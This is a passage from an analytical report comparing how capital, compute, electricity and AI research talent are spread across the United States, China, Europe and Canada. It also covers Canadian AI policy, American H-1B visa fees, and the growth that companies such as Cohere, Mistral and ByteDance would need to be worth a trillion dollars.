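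Immigration policy has given Canada a clearer advantage. In July 2023 it offered work permits to 10,000 holders of American H-1B visas, and applicants filled all the places within two days. After the United States introduced its $100,000 fee in September 2025, the Canadian government promised H-1B holders a faster immigration route and set aside C$1.7 billion to recruit more than 1,000 researchers from abroad. But it also halved its target for new foreign students to 155,000 in 2026, while exempting graduate students at public universities from its cap on study permits.

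The government also helps companies pay for computing power through a C$300 million fund, part of its C$2 billion compute strategy. The fund drew more than 1,300 applications, according to a parliamentary speech published by openparliament.ca. On 12 May 2026 the government gave C$66 million to 44 of the applicants, according to The Deep Dive's *Canada To Fund AI Firms And Take Equity Stakes*. The average grant was C$1.5 million, which would buy fewer than 30 of Nvidia's B300 chips. That amount can help a start-up adapt an existing model, but it is too little to train a competitive general one.

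In December 2024 the government had already promised Cohere much more, C$240 million towards a C$725 million purchase of computing power. Part of the government's contribution is repayable under certain conditions, according to the Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions*. The computing power comes from a Canadian data centre run by CoreWeave, an American company. Canadian data-centre operators criticised the choice, and Cohere's Nick Frosst replied that CoreWeave had won a competitive process, according to BetaKit's *Cohere secures federal backing to build multibillion-dollar Canadian AI data centre*. The critics have a point about sovereignty, because the American CLOUD Act applies to CoreWeave's servers in Canada just as it does to Microsoft's in France.

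### Pension funds, a small market and a near neighbour

Canada has the large funded pensions that most of Europe lacks, but they invest mostly abroad. The Canada Pension Plan's fund held C$714 billion in March 2025, with 12% of it in Canada and 47% in the United States. Its managers have a legal duty to seek good returns without undue risk, and keeping most of a fund that size in one medium-sized economy would be a large risk. The Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan joined Anthropic's round in September 2025, when Anthropic was worth about an eighth of its value at its listing, so investing abroad has probably left Ontario's teachers better off.

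PSP Investments, which manages the pensions of federal public servants, led Cohere's 2024 funding round and invested again in 2025 alongside the Healthcare of Ontario Pension Plan. Neither was among the investors that Dina named in October 2026. If they stayed out because they found the price too high, the government would have reason to worry about paying it.

The home market is also small. Only 12% of Canadian businesses used AI in 2025, and the government wants to raise that to 60% by 2034, according to Bloomberg Government's *Canada to Provide Funding, Buy Equity Stakes in AI Startups* (2026). In September 2026 TD Bank, one of the country's largest companies, announced a C$25 million collaboration with Cohere. If each of Canada's six largest banks spent that much every year, the banks would bring Cohere about $107 million a year. Like Mistral, it would need about $53 billion a year to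 be worth a trillion dollars.

Canadian founders and engineers can easily leave for the United States. A trade agreement lets many Canadian professionals work there without an H-1B visa, so that visa's $100,000 fee does little to keep them at home. In *Reversing the Brain Drain* (2018), Spicer, Olmstead and Goodman found that about two-thirds of the software engineering graduates they traced from three leading Canadian universities had left to work abroad. Some come back. Joelle Pineau, a Canadian who had led AI research at Meta, joined Cohere in August 2025.

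Canada's closeness to the United States should also make it easier for a Canadian developer to sell there, which it must do to grow very large. But American customers have less need for a sovereign Canadian supplier, and Cohere's models are weaker than those of the American leaders. Its annual recurring revenue would have to grow at least 130-fold to reach $53 billion, which would take about five years at its present growth rate. Cohere plans to invest C$4 billion in research and infrastructure by the end of 2031, about as much as Anthropic's compute contracts will cost in 15 days.

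## Capital, computing power, electricity and talent in the four economies

Cohere and Mistral are allowed to buy any chip on the market but have little money to spend, while ByteDance can't buy the best chips despite having the money. Country-level figures help show how much of each company's difficulty comes from its home economy.

The investment figures below come from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by Stanford University's HAI research institute. The compute shares come from *The AI Weekly* (2026), in which the Japanese bank MUFG summarises estimates by Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve. The figures for researchers come from The Economist's analysis of papers at NeurIPS, the largest AI conference. Europe includes Britain except where marked in the table.

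| Measure | United States | China | Europe | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | $20.9 billion | $4.3 billion |
| Capital expenditure of the largest companies, 2026 | about $400 billion (Amazon and Alphabet alone) | about $110 billion (ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba) | no comparable company | no comparable company |
| Share of world AI compute, 2025 | 75% | 15% | under 5%, without Britain | part of the remaining 5% |
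| Data-centre electricity, 2024 | about 185 terawatt-hours | about 105 | about 60 | about 7 (rough estimate) |
| New generating capacity, 2024 | about 49 gigawatts | about 430 | about 80, without Britain | a few |
| Workplace of NeurIPS researchers, 2025 | 32% | 37% | 16% | 2% |
| First degree of NeurIPS researchers, 2025 | 12% | about 50% | no separate figure | no separate figure |

### What private investment leaves out

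Stanford HAI takes its figures from the data company Quid, which adds up the private funding of AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. The total leaves out mergers, stock market sales and company spending from profits. China's total therefore excludes ByteDance's $30 billion AI budget and the hedge fund money that paid for DeepSeek's research in 2025. Europe's $20.9 billion almost certainly includes Britain's $5.9 billion, because the next four European countries together attracted only $10.4 billion.

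A few deals can strongly affect a country's total. OpenAI's $40 billion round in March 2025 made up 14% of the American total. Companies in Europe making generative AI, which produces text, images or code, raised only $3.2 billion that year, about 60% of it in Mistral's September round. The totals also go out of date quickly. DeepSeek raised about $15 billion in two rounds in 2026, more than all the private AI investment that Quid found in China in 2025.

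Quid also assigns money to the country of the company that receives it, so an investment in Anthropic by Singapore's state fund GIC raises the American total. The $285.9 billion therefore measures how attractive American companies are to the world's investors, and is a poor indicator of how much Americans save.

China's state money is the largest omission from the private investment figures. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that government guidance funds, which invest public money for both profit and official priorities, put $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Private investors put in $131.8 billion between 2013 and 2025. Together these come to about $316 billion, or 42% of the $757.3 billion that American companies raised privately since 2013. The sum is rough because the periods differ and some guidance funds probably joined rounds already included in Quid's private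 investment figures.

If the funds spent nearly all of their $184 billion in the ten years to 2023, they added about $18 billion a year. At that rate, China's total for 2025 would have been about $31 billion, a ninth of the American total. The US government spends much less directly. Stanford HAI puts federal AI contracts and grants at about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024, a fourteenth of what private investors supplied in 2025.

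### Who pays for the data centres

Capital expenditure fills part of the gap because it includes what platform companies spend from profits. The American figure in the table is the sum of Amazon's and Alphabet's plans for 2026, though Amazon's also covers warehouses. The Chinese figure adds ByteDance's budget to Tencent's and Alibaba's spending at their third-quarter pace, which Tencent may not keep up.

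Global capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year by May 2026, according to Epoch AI. The three Chinese companies would account for about 11% of that, which is close to most estimates of China's share of AI compute.

Europe and Canada have no cloud company on this scale. Cohere's plan to invest C$4 billion by the end of 2031 averages about C$800 million a year, including research. American companies are doing much of the building in Europe. Google, for example, plans to spend $6.4 billion on cloud infrastructure in Germany between 2026 and 2029. European developers can rent those machines, but the profit goes to Alphabet's shareholders.

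### Three ways of counting compute

About three-quarters of the performance of known chip clusters was located in the United States in May 2025, and 15% in China, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports, based on customs records, that 72% of the compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself.

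The three methods can assign the same data centre to different economies. A Google data centre in Finland is European by location and American by ownership. A data centre in Malaysia that rents chips to ByteDance is not Chinese by location or ownership, even though a Chinese company uses the chips.

China's share is the least certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. Customs records miss smuggled goods or show them on only one side of a border. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

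Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of the country's compute, with about 1.3 million H100 equivalents coming from other sources. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million. Epoch AI's estimates of smuggling range from 290,000 to 1.6 million, which would give China between about 9% and 17% of the world total. Even 17% is less than a quarter of the American share.

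A country's share of AI compute is also a poor measure of how much its model developers can use. Epoch AI found in May that the leading laboratories used only a minority of the world's total. The rest runs advertising systems, cloud customers' software and smaller models.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, from a group that campaigns for more European investment, projects that Europe will have about 21 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2031, still about 5% of the world total. The EU's envoy wants that share to reach 15% by 2030. The forecast puts China at about 15% and other countries outside the United States at about 11%, which leaves 69% for the United States.

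### Electricity

The International Energy Agency estimated in April 2025 that the world's data centres had used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, of which the United States accounted for 45%, China for 25% and Europe for 15%. The agency models this consumption from the number and type of servers, because few countries meter data centres separately. The totals cover email, video and banking as well as AI. The table's Canadian figure is even rougher, because it assumes that the 1.2 million installed servers MUFG counts in Canada use as much power each as the 33.4 million it counts in the United States.

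A country that adds more generating capacity can more easily power new data centres. China added nearly nine times as much capacity as the United States in 2024. All the world's AI data centres together could draw 29.6 gigawatts in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, about a fourteenth of what China added in 2024.

The comparison exaggerates China's advantage, because about two-thirds of its new capacity was solar, which rarely produces its full power. Growth in consumption is a better measure. China's electricity use rose by about 630 terawatt-hours in 2024, one and a half times what all the world's data centres used that year. Because China can expand supply that fast, it will not run short of power for AI soon, even though Huawei's systems need far more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work.

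In the United States, some developers have installed gas turbines beside their data centres because a grid connection would take too long. Europe is also constrained more by its grid than by a lack of power stations. The EU used less electricity in 2024 than in 2021, yet new data centres in its main hubs wait years for a connection.

### Where researchers train and work

The Economist took a random sample of 600 papers, with almost 4,000 authors, from the December 2025 NeurIPS conference and traced where the authors had studied and worked. It followed the method of MacroPolo, a think tank that had studied the 2019 and 2022 conferences. Half of the 2025 authors had taken their first degree in China, up from 29% in 2019, while the share who had taken it in the United States fell from 20% to 12%. The Economist's country counts add up to 16% of researchers in Europe, or 12% without Britain, and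 2.4% in Canada.

Conference papers probably understate American strength. As The Economist points out, Chinese academics often need such papers for promotion, while many of the best American researchers work in laboratories that publish little. Papers are also a poor guide to who can run a very large training project, a skill that perhaps a few thousand people in the world have.

A broader count by the data company Zeki, which Stanford HAI uses, leaves out China. Zeki identifies authors and inventors from papers, models and other public work, and found 220,520 in the United States in 2025, 48,520 in Germany, 34,370 in Britain, 31,450 in Canada and 18,820 in France. Canada has 76 for every 100,000 inhabitants, compared with 65 in the United States.

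### How many stay in the United States

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) tracked the 100 researchers in the 2019 NeurIPS sample who had earned their first degree in China and worked or studied at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and the other six were finishing their training.

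Even when most people stay, the few who leave can be the most important. One of the ten who went back was Yang Zhilin, whose company Moonshot AI is now worth about $50 billion. The sample is also small and includes only people who had reached the United States by 2019, so it doesn't cover younger people who never went.

Those younger people are increasingly staying in China. About a third of the NeurIPS authors with a first degree from China worked or studied there in 2019, and 68% did in 2025. Among those who had gone abroad for a graduate degree, the share who had returned rose from 12% to 28%. The Hoover Institution (2026) examined the 356 people who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers and found that more than half had never held a position outside China. Most of those who had trained in the United States had returned to China.

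A rough calculation from the 2019 data that Sheehan and Zhuang report suggests that about 38% of authors who had taken their first degree in Europe were in the United States. American institutions employed or taught 59% of all authors, and 11% of that group had taken their first degree in Europe, which is about 6.5% of all authors. Authors with a European first degree made up 17% of the total. The same calculation for China gives 55%, close to the 56% that Sheehan and Zhuang report, so the method seems sound.

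The European share has probably fallen since 2019. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) found that researchers with American or Chinese first degrees made up 75% of the top talent at American institutions in 2022, up from 58% in 2019. In The Economist's 2025 sample the figure was about 70%. That leaves about 30% for researchers with first degrees from everywhere else, including Europe, India and Canada, down from 42% in 2019.

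Canada's loss of talent is harder to measure, because few of the software engineering graduates whom Spicer and colleagues traced in 2018 were AI researchers. In Zeki's data, more AI authors and inventors left Canada than arrived in 2025, after strong inflows around 2020. *Closing America's Front Door* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that three-quarters of foreign students of all nationalities who earned American science and engineering doctorates between 2017 and 2019 still lived in the United States in 2023.

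### American visa policy since 2025

The United States still gains AI talent, but much more slowly. In Zeki's data, the twelve-month average of its net inflow fell from a peak of 325 people in 2022 to 26 in 2025. Recent moves may take time to appear in papers and patents, so the true fall may be smaller. The $100,000 H-1B fee of September 2025 came too late to have caused most of the fall.

A federal judge threw out the $100,000 H-1B visa fee as an illegal tax, according to Accounting Today's *Trump H-1B charge tests bounds of fee-setting authority* (2026). In July 2026 an appeals court refused to suspend that ruling while the government appealed, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Won't Stay Decision Blocking $100K H-1B Visa Fee*.

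In August the Department of Homeland Security proposed to reach a similar result by regulation. Its *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) would charge $103,265 for every petition that counts towards the yearly limit on H-1B visas. The original fee applied to workers hired from outside the country, whereas the new one would also cover foreign graduates already there. In September Trump extended the original fee to 21 September 2027 (The New Indian Express, *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring*, 2026), although it remained blocked (Anderson, *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*, 2026).

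A DHS proposal of 8 October could matter more for AI. Foreign graduates of American universities can work for one to three years under a scheme called Optional Practical Training, and many apply for an H-1B visa during that time. DHS wants to charge universities $70,000 to recommend a student for the scheme and $30,000 for a later extension. A university that recommended 1,000 new graduates a year would owe $70 million. O'Brien, whose organisation campaigns for more skilled immigration, expects the fees to destroy the scheme. DHS took comments until 9 November and had not finalised the rule.

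Reports of people leaving are still mostly anecdotal. *H-1B Visa Workers are Fed Up and Abandoning American Tech Jobs* (Bramwell, 2026) describes departures from companies such as Google and IBM. Through 2025, neither Europe nor Canada had gained much from the American slowdown. In Zeki's data, Britain had a net inflow of 5 people, while Germany and Canada lost more than they gained. China has probably benefited most, but its retention of graduates was rising well before the fees, as its universities improved and its companies offered better jobs.

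Even a severe rule would take years to weaken the American laboratories, because it would reduce the supply of new researchers but leave most of the existing ones in place. It would hurt start-ups sooner than Anthropic or OpenAI.

### How fast each company would have to grow

If a company is worth V billion dollars, the yearly growth that would bring it to a trillion in n years is

growth = (1000 / V)^(1/n) − 1

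ByteDance, valued at $400 billion, must become 2.5 times as valuable to reach $1 trillion. Doing so in five years would require growth of about 20% a year.

| Company | Value | Times larger at $1 trillion | Growth a year over 3 years | Over 5 years | Over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | about $700 billion (end of 2025) | 1.4 | 13% | 7% | 4% |
| ASML | about $690 billion (mid-October 2026) | 1.4 | 13% | 8% | 4% |
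| ByteDance | $400 billion (November 2026) | 2.5 | 36% | 20% | 10% |
| Alibaba | about $350 billion (end of 2025) | 2.9 | 42% | 23% | 11% |
| DeepSeek | $74 billion (September 2026, before new money) | 13.5 | 138% | 68% | 30% |
| Moonshot AI | $50 billion (October 2026) | 20 | 171% | 82% | 35% |
| Cohere | $25.5 billion (October 2026) | 39 | 240% | 108% | 44% |
| Mistral | about $24 billion (September 2026) | 42 | 247% | 111% | 45% |
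| Z.ai | about $20 billion (27 November 2026) | 50 | 268% | 119% | 48% |

Including the money it was raising, DeepSeek was worth about $81 billion, and its value would have to grow 65% a year to reach $1 trillion in five years. Tencent, Alibaba and probably ASML have lost value since the dates shown, so they need somewhat faster growth than the table gives.

Over the long run, American shares have risen by roughly 7% to 8% a year. Tencent and ASML could reach $1 trillion in five years at that rate. ByteDance's value rose from $315 billion in March 2025 to $400 billion in November 2026, or about 15% a year. At that pace it would need a little over six years.

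Few companies have matched the growth rates that the model developers need. Nvidia grew by 87% a year, from about $144 billion at the end of 2019 to about $3.3 trillion five years later. That rate would be enough for DeepSeek or Moonshot but not for Cohere or Mistral. Tesla roughly doubled in value every year, from about $30 billion in October 2016 to $1 trillion in October 2021, and Cohere and Mistral would have to grow slightly faster than that. Mistral's value grew by about 80% in the year to September 2026.

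Anthropic grew faster still. In early 2024 investors valued it at about $18 billion and its annualised revenue was about $100 million, both lower than Mistral's or Cohere's today. By July 2026 buyers of its shares valued it at $1.2 trillion. A company of Mistral's size can therefore reach a trillion dollars in under three years. But in early 2024 Anthropic already had a model that rivalled OpenAI's best, and Amazon had promised it $4 billion.

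These comparisons use famous successes, and most companies worth $25 billion never grow fortyfold. The formula also counts money raised from investors as growth. If a developer raises $100 billion along the way, its value rises by at least that much, but the new money doesn't make its earlier shareholders any richer.

### What holds each economy back

Chips are China's scarcest input. The country has plenty of electricity, the most NeurIPS authors and three platform companies able to spend about $110 billion a year. The six leading Chinese AI companies have about a tenth of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, and China has about a seventh as much compute as the United States. These gaps are similar enough to suggest that the chip shortage explains much of the difference in revenue, but low domestic prices would hold revenue down even if Nvidia could sell freely in China.

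Canada has the opposite pattern. It has 14% as many AI authors and inventors as the United States, and its economy is about 8% as large, but its AI companies attracted only 1.5% as much private investment. Canadian pension funds have ample savings but invest most of them elsewhere. Late-stage money is scarce because investors see few Canadian companies with a large enough market. More public research funding would do little to change that.

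Europe is also short of capital. Germany, Britain and France together have almost half as many AI authors and inventors as the United States, but all of Europe attracted about 7% as much private investment. A European developer with ten times its present funds could order chips at once, but it would still have to wait for grid connections or rent computing power from an American cloud company.

American developers have the most of nearly every resource, yet Anthropic had to rent $5 billion of compute at short notice in one quarter. Their limit is how quickly suppliers can deliver chips, buildings and power. Over a decade, a smaller inflow of foreign researchers could become a second limit.

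The country figures don't show how far Europe's low investment is a cause of weak companies and how far it may be a result, since investors put money where they expect companies to succeed. The next two years should provide better evidence, because Mistral and Cohere have both just raised more money than ever before. If Mistral's models catch up once it has several times as many chips, lack of capital was its main problem. If the models improve and large customers still buy from Anthropic, the problem was lack of demand, which more data centres and researchers wouldn't fix.
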